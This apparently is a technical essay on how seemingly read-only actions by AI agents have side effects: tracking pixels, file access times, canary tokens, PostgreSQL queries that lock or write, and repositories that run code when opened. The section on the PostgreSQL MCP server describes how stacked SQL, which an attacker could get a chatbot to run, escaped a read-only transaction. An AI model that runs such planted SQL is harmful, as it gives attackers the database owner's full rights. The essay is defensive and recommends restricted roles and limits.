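A tracking pixel is a tiny image that the sender keeps on a server instead of including in the email. Each recipient's copy has a different address for it:

```
<img src="https://news.example/open.gif?id=8841-maria" width="1" height="1">
```

When Maria's mail program displays the message, it requests the image, and the sender's server records that copy 8841 has been opened. CNIL's *On tracking pixels in emails* (2026), a recommendation from France's data protection authority, describes the pixel as an instruction to the reader's device to send back information, such as the identifier and the IP address. An agent that opens the message in the user's browser also sends this request, while an agent that receives only the text does not.

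Some marketers phone a prospective customer as soon as the person opens their message, according to *Robust identification of email tracking* (2018). CNIL mentions senders who stop writing to people who never open their messages, and others who keep records of openings to help show that they delivered legally required notices. If an agent opens such a notice, the sender may gain evidence that the user received it, even if the user has never seen it.

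In France most of these uses need the recipient's consent. Pixels used only to remove inactive addresses from a mailing list can be exempt, but CNIL says the sender should then normally keep just the date of the last opening, without the time. The recipient can't check what the sender keeps. Blocking remote images is more dependable because the server then receives no request.

Estimates of how common tracking is depend heavily on the kind of email. Englehardt, Han and Narayanan (2018), in *I never signed up for this!*, used a program to sign up for mailing lists and by 2017 had collected 12,618 emails from 902 senders. Of the emails, 70% contained known trackers, and about 29% gave the reader's email address to at least one third party when opened. Filtering out known trackers cut these leaks by 87%. PortSwigger's *50% of high-ranked domains can see when you open an email* (2019) reports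 that Hu, Peng and Wang found tracking links in 24.6% of 2.3 million messages sent to disposable inboxes, which people often use to register for websites. This figure is probably lower because such inboxes receive many account messages.

Proton's *Spam Watch* (2025) followed 50 large US retailers from 4 November to 1 December 2025. Of these, 80% put trackers in every marketing email, while a few, including H&M and New Balance, used none. Proton sells an email service that blocks trackers, but the result fits the earlier evidence that tracking is normal in marketing.

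### Fetching every image in advance

Some mail services fetch images through their own servers, which hides the reader's IP address. But if the service waits until the reader opens the message, the request for the image's unique URL still reveals that the message was opened. *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, describes how the mail server can prevent this by fetching everything as soon as the message arrives, so the timing of the request no longer depends on the reader.

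Apple announced a version of this, Mail Privacy Protection, in June 2021. Users had to turn it on, according to MacRumors' *Apple Putting a Stop to Email Tracking Pixels With Mail Privacy Protection* (2021), but Apple offered it to them when they upgraded. Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* says that the Mail app downloads remote content in the background whether or not the user looks at the message. The requests pass through two relays run by different organisations. The first has access to the user's IP address and the second to the content, but neither has access to both.

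Suppose a shop emails 1,000 people and 300 of them read the message. Half of the readers and half of the non-readers use Apple's feature. The shop's server receives 500 advance requests for the people with the feature and 150 requests from the readers without it, so it counts 650 openings instead of 300. The advance requests arrive whether or not those people read the message. The shop can discard requests from Apple's relays, but then it can't tell whether any of those 500 people read it.

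Prefetching deleted Backpack's pages in 2005, but here it protects the reader. A pixel is requested only to produce a log entry, and that entry reveals what the reader did only if the request depends on it. Prefetching removes that dependence, although the sender can still learn from the background request that the message reached a working mailbox.

The feature may not always work as described. Cardwell reports in *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work* that Mail on two iPhones waited for hours without fetching any images, then loaded them all when the user opened the message. The relays hid the IP address, but the sender still learned that the message had been opened. Apple told Cardwell that the feature was working as expected. Tests on two phones connected to one person's mail account can't show how widespread the problem is, and Cardwell suggests that the type of account may be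 the cause. Still, anyone relying on the feature has reason to test it. Cardwell recommends turning it off and choosing two other settings, "Hide IP Address" and "Block All Remote Content". With these, the phone requests nothing until the user asks for the images.

### File access times

Opening a local file sends nothing to anyone, but it can still write to the disk. Unix-like systems store the time of each file's last access, or atime, and traditionally updated it on every read. Corbet (2007) explains in *Once upon atime* that even reading data already in memory therefore caused a disk write. Ingo Molnar, a Linux developer, called this "perhaps the most stupid Unix design idea of all times" and thought that removing these updates would speed up everyday Linux more than ten years of improvements to its file cache had.

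Administrators can turn the updates off with an option called noatime, but some programs need them. The mail program Mutt, for example, marks a mailbox as having new mail if the file has changed since somebody last read it. Clean-up tools use access times to find temporary files that nobody needs any more.

Linux developers settled on a compromise called relatime. If a is the recorded access time, m the time the contents last changed, and c the time the file's details (such as its permissions) last changed, Linux records a new access time only when

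a ≤ m, or a ≤ c, or a is more than 24 hours old.

Mutt needs only the comparison with the modification time, and the clean-up tools can use the daily update. Relatime became the default in Linux 2.6.30 (Corbet, 2009, *Kernel development*), and the manual page *mount(8)* still lists it as the default. The strictatime option restores the old behaviour.

The compromise also makes the signal less precise. Suppose someone edits report 17 at 9:00 on Monday. The first read, at 10:00, updates the access time. Another at 15:00 doesn't, so a colleague who checks that evening sees 10:00 and can't tell that anyone read the report again. A read at 11:00 on Tuesday updates it again, because the recorded time is now 25 hours old. With noatime, the colleague would see none of these reads. A monitoring program could still detect them, since Linux can notify programs when someone reads a file.

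These small writes can add up on btrfs, a Linux file system that writes each changed block to a new location instead of overwriting the old one. It keeps the old block if a snapshot, a saved earlier state of the disk, still needs it. *Atime and btrfs* (Corbet, 2012) describes a test in which Alexander Block searched a set of files for a word and lost 2.2 GB of free space. He had copied 4 GB of files and made ten snapshots, according to the message on LWN. The search changed every file's access time, so btrfs had to store new copies of the files' records. On a nearly full disk, a read can fail for lack of space.

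Another copy of the message on LWN (2012) shows that Block changed the system's date to get around the once-a-day limit. Repeating the search every few minutes would therefore not normally use up 2.2 GB each time. But the Btrfs documentation still warns of the problem when someone reads many files soon after a snapshot and the files' access times are over a day old. It also warns that mounting a disk as read-only can write to it, because Btrfs may first finish changes left over from a crash. Administrators also need the nologreplay option to prevent this.

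### Audit logs and canary tokens

An audit log records who opened which file, and ordinary users can't switch it off. Often nobody reads an entry for months, if ever. A hospital may check its log only after a patient complains, and then ask a nurse why the nurse's account opened that patient's record. The nurse has to answer even if an AI agent using the account opened the record while looking for something else.

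A canary token is a decoy that raises an alarm when someone opens it, such as a document called "passwords" that no one has a legitimate reason to open. Some decoy documents contain a remote image and work like a tracking pixel, so a program that extracts only the text won't trigger them. Others rely on the file server, which raises the alarm when anyone opens the file, even if they extract only the text.

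A decoy can also be a cloud service key that looks usable. Reading the key is harmless, but using it sends an alert. Suppose an agent can't log in to a server, finds such a key in an old configuration file, and asks the cloud provider which account it belongs to. That request changes nothing in the account, and a careful engineer might make it before doing anything riskier, but to the security team it looks like a thief testing a stolen key.

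### An agent that sorts messages and reviews candidates

On Saturday evening, a hiring manager asks an agent to sort 60 unread emails and compare 20 job candidates. The agent works in the manager's browser, logged in to the manager's accounts, with image loading turned on.

| What the agent does | Signal | How the other party may react |
|---|---|---|
| Opens 60 emails | About 15 senders learn of it, if a quarter of the messages contain trackers | A salesperson phones the manager |
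| Opens a message that requests a receipt | The mail program may confirm that the manager has read it | The sender expects an answer |
| Views 20 profiles | Each candidate sees the manager's name | A candidate turns down another offer |
| Opens the shared interview notes | A colleague sees the manager's icon | The colleague assumes the manager has read the comments |
| Opens 20 files in the personnel system | The audit log gains 20 entries | Security staff ask why, on a Saturday evening |

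All these signals carry the manager's name, so the people who receive them have no reason to suspect an agent. Some will wrongly conclude that the manager read their messages, when the manager may not have read any. But the speed may reveal the agent. CNIL lists unusual or massive openings among the signs of automated behaviour that senders look for when they investigate fraud.

There seem to be few, if any, published incidents in which an agent accidentally alerted a sender or a profile's owner by reading something. This is only weak evidence that such alerts are rare, because a candidate who gets a profile-view notice sees nothing unusual to report.

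### Phantom compensation

If the manager now cancels the task, the agent can mark the 60 emails as unread and delete its notes. It can't make the candidate forget the visit or recover the other offer. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, call this kind of failure phantom compensation: the agent cancels an effect, but somebody's reaction to it remains. In slightly simplified form, their pattern is:

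```
externalize(a, e)        the agent's action a has an outside effect e
externalize_ext(S, x)    an outside party S does x
dep(x <- e)              S had seen e when it did x
cmp(c, a)                the agent takes a corrective action c
neutralizes(c, e)        c cancels e
survives(x)              x remains
```

In their example, an agent sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it, but the supplier has already acted on the offer. The withdrawal succeeds, but the agent can't undo the supplier's action because the agent didn't perform it.

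Trofimov and Novikov exclude anomalies on the "read side" from their model, so applying the pattern to reads extends their argument. The extension is small, because a read that sends a notice has an outside effect, just as an offer does. The decoy key example matches every part of the pattern. The agent's request sets off an alarm, and the security team locks the engineer's account. When the engineer explains, the team closes the alarm, but someone still has to unlock the account.

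Most signals from reads are even harder to correct, because nothing cancels the original effect either. For example, marking an email as unread does not remove the entry from the sender's log. Trofimov and Novikov would classify that entry as a residue, an effect that remains after the agent abandons its task. Any reaction to the entry is a further effect.

They conclude that once an outside party has seen an effect and acted on it, only controlling its visibility beforehand could have helped. This follows almost directly from their definitions, and they leave formal proofs to later work. People can reverse their own reactions, as the security team does when it unlocks the account, but the agent can only ask them to, and by then the candidate's other offer may have gone to someone else. None of the six agent systems that Trofimov and Novikov compare controls such reactions. They also surveyed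 the use of MCP's standard tool labels, none of which can be used to specify who will see an effect.

The side effects of reads are often easy to control beforehand. The manager's agent could fetch the emails with BODY.PEEK and without remote images, refuse receipts, switch LinkedIn to private mode, and work from a copy of the interview notes. Its reads in the personnel system would still appear in the audit log. If the agent can't avoid a signal, the host can tell the manager who will receive it and ask for approval, for example "20 candidates will see that you viewed their profiles". It has to ask before the agent opens the first profile, because the agent can't undo the signal once it has viewed a profile.

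## Database queries that lock, overload or modify the data they read

Programs usually read a database with SELECT, a command in the query language SQL. A SELECT can change stored data, delay other people's work or run up a large bill, though people tend to think of it as harmless, like GET. PostgreSQL, a free database program that many companies use, is a good example because its documentation describes many of these effects in detail.

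Most of these queries involve transactions, which are groups of statements that the database treats as one unit. COMMIT makes the changes permanent, and ROLLBACK discards them.

### Queries that write

A SELECT can call functions, and a function may do more than calculate a value. Suppose the document server's developer has written a function called record_view, which adds a row to a table of views and returns the new total:

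```
SELECT title, record_view(id) FROM reports WHERE id = 17;
```

The query returns a title and a number, as it would if the function it called only counted letters. Someone has to read the function's code to find out that it writes data.

PostgreSQL also accepts a deletion inside a query:

```
WITH old AS (DELETE FROM reports WHERE year < 2020 RETURNING *)
SELECT count(*) FROM old;
```

This statement counts the old reports and deletes them. A host that approves anything beginning with SELECT or WITH would run both examples without asking.

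Some built-in functions take locks. With pg_advisory_lock, a program can reserve a number, such as 17, and other programs that request the same number have to wait. PostgreSQL's *13.3. Explicit Locking* warns about calling this function in a query with a LIMIT of 100 rows. PostgreSQL may call the function before it applies the limit, so the program can end up holding locks for rows the query didn't return. All locks share a fixed amount of memory, with room for tens or hundreds of thousands of these advisory locks, so a SELECT that locks every row number in a table of a million rows could leave the server unable to grant any lock.

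Even a SELECT that calls no functions can write to the disk. PostgreSQL's "visibility map" records which 8 kB pages of a table contain only rows that every transaction can see, so that later clean-ups can skip those pages. In version 19, according to PostgreSQL (2026), queries that read a table can mark pages in this map. Previously, only the clean-up command and one form of a bulk-loading command could do so. Melanie Plageman, the developer credited with the change, suggested on PostgreSQL's mailing list that leaving it out of the release notes might confuse users. By the observer test, such a query is still read-only for everyone who uses the data, because their results stay the same, but an administrator who watches disk activity can see the difference.

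### EXPLAIN ANALYZE

PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command previews how the database would carry out a statement, for example whether it would read a whole table or use an index, and estimates how much work that would take. Adding the word ANALYZE produces real timings by executing the statement. PostgreSQL's documentation page *EXPLAIN* warns that the command discards the rows a SELECT would return but that "other side effects of the statement will happen as usual". Running EXPLAIN ANALYZE on the first query above adds a view to report 17, and running it on the second deletes the old reports. EXPLAIN ANALYZE can also take much longer than the query itself because measuring the timings adds work.

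For statements that change data, the manual recommends this pattern:

```
BEGIN;
EXPLAIN ANALYZE ...;
ROLLBACK;
```

The rollback restores the tables, but some effects remain. If the statement inserts a report and PostgreSQL assigns it the number 18 from a counter, the next real report gets 19, because the rollback doesn't reset the counter. A session-level advisory lock also survives the rollback. If a function has sent an email or contacted another server, the rollback doesn't undo that either. The test also locks the rows it changes until the rollback, so a colleague who tries to edit one of them has to wait.

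Plain EXPLAIN plans a statement without executing it, but planning can still run code. Developers can label a function IMMUTABLE, meaning that it always returns the same result for the same input and changes nothing. When a query calls such a function with fixed values, PostgreSQL may run the function during planning to calculate the result. PostgreSQL makes some checks on functions with this label, but they can miss a function that calls another function that writes. Plain EXPLAIN can therefore modify data if a function is wrongly labeled.

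### A queue behind a slow SELECT

In PostgreSQL, every SELECT locks the tables it reads. Many queries can hold this lock on the same table at once. It conflicts only with the strongest lock, ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, which many changes to a table's structure require.

Suppose an agent runs a SELECT that compares every report with every other, and a minute later a developer tries to add a column to the reports table. The change takes a few milliseconds once PostgreSQL can start it. Staff open 20 reports a second, and the server accepts PostgreSQL's default of 100 connections.

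| Time | Who | Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Agent | Long SELECT on the reports table | Runs with a weak lock |
| 9:01:00 | Developer | ALTER TABLE, to add a column | Waits for the agent's query to end |
| 9:01:01 | Maria | Short SELECT, to open report 17 | Waits behind the developer |
| 9:01:06 | Another employee | Any query, on any table | The server refuses the connection, because about 100 are in use |
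| 9:10:00 | Agent | The long SELECT ends | The column appears, and the waiting queries run |

Maria's query could run alongside the agent's, but it waits because the developer had already requested a lock that conflicts with both. If new reads could go ahead of that request, a steady stream of short ones could keep the developer waiting forever. The pg_statviz project's announcement of its monitoring tool, *pg_statviz 1.2 released with PostgreSQL 19 support and new features* (2026), uses the term "soft block" for a session waiting on another that is merely ahead of it in the queue.

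No preview of the agent's query or the developer's command would have revealed the problem, because each is harmless on its own. The agent sees a slow query that succeeded. Administrators should now find the cause more easily, because PostgreSQL 19 logs long lock waits by default, according to the June draft of its release notes (PostgreSQL, 2026). The threshold is one second unless the administrator changes it, according to a review of the test version by ClickHouse, a database company.

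Even a SELECT that takes a millisecond can block the developer for as long as its transaction stays open, because PostgreSQL normally holds a lock until the transaction ends. PostgreSQL's manual advises against keeping transactions open while waiting for user input, but hosts that ask for approval can easily do this. If a host opens a transaction, lets the agent read report 17 and then asks the user to approve an edit, the lock remains while the host waits for the user's answer.

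### Row locks, old rows and standby servers

A program can use SELECT FOR UPDATE to read a row it is about to change. PostgreSQL then makes other transactions that try to change or lock that row wait until the first one ends, while ordinary reads continue. PostgreSQL records the lock in the row itself, so the query also writes to disk. An agent that copied such a query from an application's code just to look at report 17 would stop the report's owner from saving an edit until the agent's transaction ended.

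Long reads also delay cleanup. When somebody edits a row, PostgreSQL keeps the old version for transactions that started earlier, and a process called vacuum removes it once none of them can need it. One long query can delay this cleanup in every table of the database, including tables it never reads. Suppose users change 1,000 rows a second and each old version takes up 200 bytes. After an hour, the database holds 720 MB of old rows that vacuum can't remove, and after a 60-hour weekend, about 43 GB. These rows slow later queries. In PostgreSQL's default mode, a transaction that has finished its reads and sits idle keeps its table locks but usually doesn't hold back vacuum. In the stricter modes, which give the whole transaction one fixed view of the data, it also holds back vacuum.

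Many companies therefore send long queries to a standby, a second server that copies every change from the main one. But when the main server removes an old row and sends that change on, a query on the standby may still need the row. The standby can delay the change, which leaves everyone who reads from it with older data, or it can cancel the query. By default, it delays the change for up to 30 seconds and then cancels the query. Administrators can instead have the standby report which rows its queries need, and the main server then keeps them. This lets the queries finish, but the main server again has old rows it can't clean up, which is the problem the standby was meant to prevent.

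Version 19 adds a command that lets a program wait until the standby has received a particular change, so that users can see what they just saved. If a long query delays the changes, those users have to wait too.

Reads that no user requested can also cause problems on a standby. To copy changes faster, PostgreSQL looks ahead in the stream of changes and fetches the data pages it will need next. In *Postgres recovery_prefetch Considered Harmful and Causing Outages*, Schneider (2026) traced production outages to this feature. Stephen Frost had pointed out on a developers' mailing list in February 2021, during the feature's development, that it could request the same pages repeatedly. According to Schneider, the developers assumed the effect couldn't be that bad.

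### Queries that cost too much

A query without a suitable index has to read the whole table. Suppose a server's 64 GB of memory holds most of the data that staff use every day, and an agent runs such a query on a 400 GB table. PostgreSQL limits how much of its own cache a large scan can take over, but the operating system's file cache has no such limit. The scan can push the everyday data out of memory, and reports that use it then open slowly until the server has read it from disk again.

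Sorting uses memory as well. PostgreSQL's memory limit applies to each sort or similar step in a query. If an administrator sets the limit to 256 MB, a query with eight such steps can use 2 GB, and ten agents running it at once can use 20 GB. If the machine runs out of memory, Linux may kill one of PostgreSQL's processes, and PostgreSQL then disconnects everyone and restarts.

In a data warehouse, a database for analysing very large collections, the same scan may cost money directly. Google's BigQuery, for example, can charge for each query by the amount of data it reads. Suppose a warehouse charges $6 per terabyte and an agent wants to know what a 5-terabyte table of website visits looks like:

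```
SELECT * FROM visits LIMIT 10;
```

A query that changes no data can still be expensive in a data warehouse that charges by the amount of data read. At $6 per terabyte, a query that selects every column of a 5-terabyte table costs $30, and 20 variations of it cost $600. Adding LIMIT 10 usually doesn't lower the cost, because it reduces the number of rows returned but not the amount of data read. Selecting fewer columns does lower it, because warehouses usually store each column separately. If the table has 40 columns of equal size, a query that names two of them reads 0.25 terabytes and costs $1.50.

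In Redis, an in-memory database, the KEYS command lists every key that matches a pattern. Redis runs almost all commands one at a time, so other clients have to wait while KEYS goes through the whole database. If it checks 25 million keys a second, a database with 500 million keys stops responding for 20 seconds. Redis's access rules classify KEYS as both "read" and "dangerous". SCAN does the same job in small batches, so other commands can run in between.

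### What a read-only transaction forbids

PostgreSQL refuses most changes in a transaction declared READ ONLY. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, the forbidden commands include GRANT, REVOKE and all CREATE, ALTER and DROP commands. EXPLAIN ANALYZE also fails if the statement it would run is forbidden. The transaction can still write to temporary tables, which are visible only within the session that created them. The manual calls this restriction a "high-level notion of read-only" that doesn't prevent all writes to disk.

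The rule also applies inside functions, so the query with record_view fails, and so does the query that deletes old reports. SELECT FOR UPDATE fails too. But a read-only transaction can still take advisory locks, send notifications to other programs connected to the database, and disconnect other sessions if the account has permission. It can also hold up a schema change for as long as any other transaction can.

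Until recently, a read-only transaction in PostgreSQL could change rows on another PostgreSQL server through postgres_fdw, an extension that makes the other server's tables look like local ones. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* for version 19, published on 19 November 2026, list a fix that passes the read-only status on to the other server. The fix covers only this extension, so a function that opens its own connection to another database can still write there.

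### How the PostgreSQL MCP server's read-only mode failed

Anthropic published an MCP server in November 2024 as an example of how to connect agents to PostgreSQL. It was supposed to let an agent run any query without changing anything. For each call, it started a read-only transaction, sent the agent's text to the database, returned the result and rolled the transaction back.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how an MCP server's read-only transaction failed to protect a PostgreSQL database. The software that passed SQL to PostgreSQL accepted several statements in a single string. The first statement could therefore end the read-only transaction, and PostgreSQL ran the rest with the account's full permissions. The server's rollback at the end couldn't undo their changes. An attacker without direct access to the database could exploit this by persuading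 a chatbot that used the server to run the SQL, for example by presenting it as part of a planned migration.

PostgreSQL enforced the read-only transaction correctly. The mistake was sending untrusted text through the same channel as the commands that start and end the transaction.

An independent researcher reported the flaw eight days after the first release. Datadog found it separately and reported it, with a fix, in April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server, applied the fix the same month. Anthropic fixed its source code on 29 May and archived the project that day, but never released the fixed version as a package. In August people were still downloading the faulty package about 21,000 times a week.

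The repaired server sends the text as a prepared statement, a form in which PostgreSQL accepts only one statement at a time. It also closes the connection after each call. The old server reused connections, so a setting that one caller changed stayed in force for the next. Datadog demonstrated this by lowering the query time limit to one millisecond, which made any later query on that connection fail if it took longer.

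Reused connections can also carry a read-only setting to programs that need to write. Brown (2026), in *Poisoned Postgres connection pools*, describes a live database that suddenly began rejecting new rows with an error about a read-only transaction. Brown's company, PlanetScale, runs databases for other firms. It has helped many customers with this error and attributes every case to the way programs share connections. A careless attempt to make an agent's session safe by setting it to read-only could therefore stop an application that shares its connections from saving anything.

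### Roles with only SELECT rights

A separate database account (a "role" in PostgreSQL) that can only read certain tables is more dependable protection. PostgreSQL checks the role's permissions each time a statement uses a table, regardless of how the statement got there or whether a transaction has ended. With such a role, the escape from Anthropic's server could not have deleted a table. Datadog recommends a restricted role but points out that it wouldn't have prevented the change to the time limit.

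Later failures support the same conclusion. AWS publishes a PostgreSQL MCP server that checks the text of each query and rejects those that aren't read-only. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), a September security notice, reports that a specially written export command could pass this check and run programs on the database's host machine. In a related notice, AWS (2026) calls a role with minimal rights the strongest control, because the database then enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches it". The news site Forkast makes the same argument about a flaw in another product, Postgres MCP Pro, and advises giving the agent a role that can't read files on the server. If the role lacks the permission that a harmful statement needs, the database blocks the statement even when it takes a form that the text check didn't anticipate.

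A SELECT-only role can still modify data by calling a function that its author has set to run with the author's rights instead of the caller's. By default, every role may call a new function, so if record_view is set up this way, the restricted role can write through it. A read-only transaction would stop that, so the two protections are worth combining. Neither prevents slow queries or long waits.

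### Replicas, timeouts and cost limits

On a standby, PostgreSQL refuses every change to the data, including changes attempted by functions, and no session can switch this off. A standby (or read replica) used only for an agent's queries also keeps their load off the main server. However, its data is slightly old, and it occasionally cancels queries. If the administrator sets the standby to report which rows its queries still need, the agent's long queries can again delay cleanup on the main server.

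Time limits address the queue in the example. The most effective one belongs to the developer, who can set lock_timeout to two seconds before adding the column. If the agent's query is still running after that, the developer's command gives up, Maria's query goes ahead, and the developer can try again later. The agent's side needs limits too, which an administrator can attach to its role:

```
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN CONNECTION LIMIT 3;
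GRANT SELECT ON reports TO agent_reader;
ALTER ROLE agent_reader SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
ALTER ROLE agent_reader SET statement_timeout = '30s';
ALTER ROLE agent_reader SET idle_in_transaction_session_timeout = '10s';
```

The fourth line stops any statement after 30 seconds, and the fifth ends a session that sits idle in an open transaction for ten seconds. But the last three lines only set defaults, which any session can change with a single command. They protect against accidents, but not against an agent that follows planted instructions or decides its query needs more time. The role can't override the first two lines, so it can't open a fourth connection or give itself more rights. A host can make the defaults harder to bypass by accepting one statement per call, rolling back afterwards and using a new connection each time.

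PostgreSQL has no built-in limit on a query's estimated cost. A host could run plain EXPLAIN first and refuse any query whose estimate exceeds a threshold, but PostgreSQL's manual describes the estimate as the planner's guess, in arbitrary units. The estimate also excludes time spent waiting for locks. Administrators can limit how much temporary data a large sort writes to disk, and ordinary roles can't change that limit.

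Warehouses offer better control because they can measure what they charge for before a query runs. BigQuery can report how much data a query would read without running it, and can reject, at no charge, a query that would read more than a set limit. With a limit of 0.5 terabytes, it would refuse the agent's $30 query and accept the $1.50 one. But the limit applies to each query, so an agent that sends 400 of the cheaper ones still spends $600 unless the administrator also sets a daily quota.

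## Code that runs when a software project is opened, indexed or tested

Opening a folder of source code just to look at it can run code the developer has never seen, much as a SELECT can run a function whose code the caller has never seen. Some project files specify programs for other tools to run, and many tools can determine how a project is put together only by running part of it.

Suppose a stranger offers the document server's developer a plugin, delivered as a zip file. The developer unpacks it and asks an agent to review it without changing anything. Each of these steps looks like reading:

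| Step | What the tool wants to learn | What it may run |
|---|---|---|
| Check the Git status | Which files have changed | A helper program named in the project's Git settings |
| Open the folder in an editor | Which tasks the project defines | Tasks set to start when the folder opens |
| Index the code | Which functions exist | Build scripts and macros |
| List the tests | The tests' names | Every statement outside a function in the test files |
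| Look up the dependencies | Their names and versions | The packages' setup code |

This code usually runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read the developer's passwords and send them elsewhere, although in a legitimate project it rarely does more than compile something.

### Git settings and the ownership check

Git, the version control program most developers use, stores a project's settings in a hidden ".git" folder. One setting, core.fsmonitor, can name a helper program that reports changed files to Git, which saves time in large projects. Heaton (2026) explains in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* that Git runs this helper during any command that refreshes its list of files, including "git status" and "git diff".

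On shared computers, this let one user run commands as another. Arch Linux's *CVE-2022-24765 log* traces the flaw to Git's failure to check who owned a folder before running commands from its settings. Git looks for a .git folder in the current folder and then in each folder above it, so one planted in a shared place such as /tmp could affect everything below, even if the victim never deliberately opened the attacker's project. Bjarmason (2022), a Git developer, pointed out in *CVE-2022-24765 and core.sharedRepository* that a command prompt may run "git status" automatically, so moving into a folder could start the helper.

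In April 2022 Git's developers released a fix that makes Git refuse to work in a project that belongs to another user unless the person running it has listed the folder as safe. Bjarmason had proposed a narrower check that would stop Git only when the settings named a helper of this kind. By his account, others preferred the broad check because other settings can also name programs, nobody knew how all the outside tools used Git, and the news would prompt people to look for similar flaws. King, another Git developer, replied with a list of settings that can name programs. For example, "git diff" can run a program named in the project's settings to convert a file to text before comparing it.

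The check protects people from other users' folders, but not from files they accept from a stranger. The day after the release, Maitin-Shepard (2022) objected in *Limitations of ownership checking fox for CVE-2022-24765* that whoever unpacks an archive owns everything in it. The plugin in the example would therefore pass the check. Maitin-Shepard also noted that Git offered no safe way to run "git status" in an untrusted project, and proposed a "--safe" option.

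### Editor tasks and Workspace Trust

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, lets a project define tasks, which are commands such as "compile the plugin" or "start a test server". The definitions are in the project's .vscode folder, so they are downloaded with the project, and a task can start as soon as someone opens the project in VS Code. Fake recruiters used this against developers in a campaign known as Contagious Interview, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026). They persuaded developers to download and trust a project, and VS Code then ran a task from it.

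Since 2021, VS Code's Workspace Trust feature has asked users whether they trust a project's authors. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* (2021) explains that the editor has to ask because it can't tell whether code is malicious. Until the user says yes, the project stays in Restricted Mode. The user can read and edit files, but VS Code turns off tasks, debugging, AI agents, many extensions and some project settings. It also blocks the built-in terminal, because some command shells automatically run files in the current folder.

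VS Code requires users to trust a project before it will even list the project's tasks, according to the current *Workspace Trust* documentation. Listing tasks can run code, because some build tools define their tasks in a script and editors usually run that script to get the list.

VS Code used to show a dialog box when somebody opened a new folder, asking whether they trusted the folder. It now opens the folder in Restricted Mode and shows a banner, so a person who only wants to read the files doesn't have to answer. But Restricted Mode can't stop a malicious extension that ignores it.

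### Language servers that run the code they index

Editors get error messages and code completion from a language server, a program that keeps an index of the whole project. Reading the source files isn't enough to index a Rust project. A Rust package can include a build script, which runs before compilation and may write more source code. It can also use procedural macros, small programs that the compiler runs to turn one piece of code into another. If a macro creates a function called open_report, that name may not appear anywhere in the source files, and the language server has to run the macro to find the function.

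The language server rust-analyzer runs build scripts and macros by default. The *Security* page of its manual warns that it "assumes that all code is trusted". A project's settings can also replace the Rust compiler with any other program. Some editors ask the user first. RustRover shows a dialog that lists these risks the first time someone opens a project, according to JetBrains' *Project security*. Zed starts no language server until the user trusts the project, according to its *Worktree trust*.

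Rust developers discussed the problem in *Build Security* (2026), a thread on their forum. One of them wrote that people understand the danger of running untrusted code, but are surprised that "merely viewing Rust code can be dangerous too". They also worried that an incomplete sandbox would give users a false sense of security. Another participant had heard that Rust's security staff didn't want to treat the compiler as a barrier against untrusted code. Users can switch off build scripts and macros in rust-analyzer, but the index then lacks whatever they would have generated, and the editor may report errors in correct code.

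### Listing tests

A test runner needs a list of a project's tests before it can run them. pytest, a widely used test runner for Python, has an option called --collect-only that prints the list without running any test. To make the list, pytest imports each test file, and importing a Python file executes every statement outside a function. Suppose the plugin contains this file:

```
# test_plugin.py
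import reports
db = reports.connect("localhost")
db.delete_all()               # runs when pytest lists the tests

def test_add():               # runs only when pytest runs this test
    assert db.add("Sales in the north").id == 1
```

The author probably wanted each test run to start with an empty database. If the developer is running a copy of the document server on the same machine, listing the tests deletes the server's reports, and pytest still prints a normal list.

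Python's built-in test runner, unittest, also finds tests by importing the files that contain them. An editor that shows tests in a side panel may repeat the search whenever somebody saves a file. A program could instead find most test names by reading the files as plain text, but it would miss any tests that the code creates during the import. Careful authors put statements that delete files, for example, inside functions that run only with the tests, but a reviewer can't assume that a stranger has done so.

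### Reading a Python package's metadata

pip, the standard package tool for Python, downloads the libraries that a project needs. It accepts two kinds of package. A wheel is ready to install and contains a text file with its name, version and dependencies. A source distribution contains source code and instructions for building it. Traditionally, it included a script called setup.py that could calculate the version and dependencies as it ran, so pip had to run the script to determine the package's dependencies.

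Two pip commands that seem suitable for inspecting a package can run code from a source distribution. "pip download" saves packages without installing them, and "pip install --dry-run" reports what pip would install. According to pip's documentation, "pip download" determines which packages it needs in the same way as a real installation.

In 2022, the security researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt discovered that a dry run can execute packages' setup code. In an account that zahlman quotes in *Python packaging*, Dolan-Gavitt describes starting a dry run on all 397,267 packages in PyPI, Python's public package index, to search for packages with a fault in their arithmetic. The setup code left a mess that took a long time to clean up, including two cartoon pictures in the home folder, and one package tried to run a command as administrator. Dolan-Gavitt's article *Someone's Been Messing With My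 Subnormals!* (moyix, 2022) advises against repeating this without a good sandbox.

Many of those packages had wheels, so pip did not run code from all of them. The security company Checkmarx had earlier estimated, in *Automatic Execution of Code Upon Package Download on Python Package Manager*, that about a third of PyPI's packages run code on download. At that rate, a complete dry run would execute code from about 130,000 packages.

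Newer standards put a source distribution's name and version in its file name and in static text files. In early 2025, zahlman made a package that followed all of these standards and tested it with pip 25.0. The test used "pip download" with an option to ignore dependencies, so pip needed only the name and version, which the package supplied in four places. pip still started the build to check that the built package would have the right name and version. A reply in the forum thread *Pip download (just the source packages, no building, no metadata, etc.)* explains that pip originally double-checked these during the build because no standard then required the file name to include them.

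With the option `--only-binary=:all:`, pip accepts only wheels, so it fails for packages that have none. For those, zahlman recommends downloading the file from PyPI's website, which doesn't run any code in the file.

Even a security scan can run code from the project it examines. The scanner Snyk calls pip, npm and similar tools to find out which libraries a project uses. Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust* warns that this may run code on the user's computer.

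### Install scripts in npm

npm, the package tool for JavaScript, keeps names and versions in a text file and can read them without running anything. For years, however, it ran scripts from every package it installed. Honest packages use these scripts to compile parts of themselves, and attackers use them to steal passwords. Version 12, released in July 2026, skips the scripts of a project's dependencies unless the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Robert calls this the first break with the old behaviour in sixteen years, and notes that pnpm, a rival tool, made the same change in January 2025.

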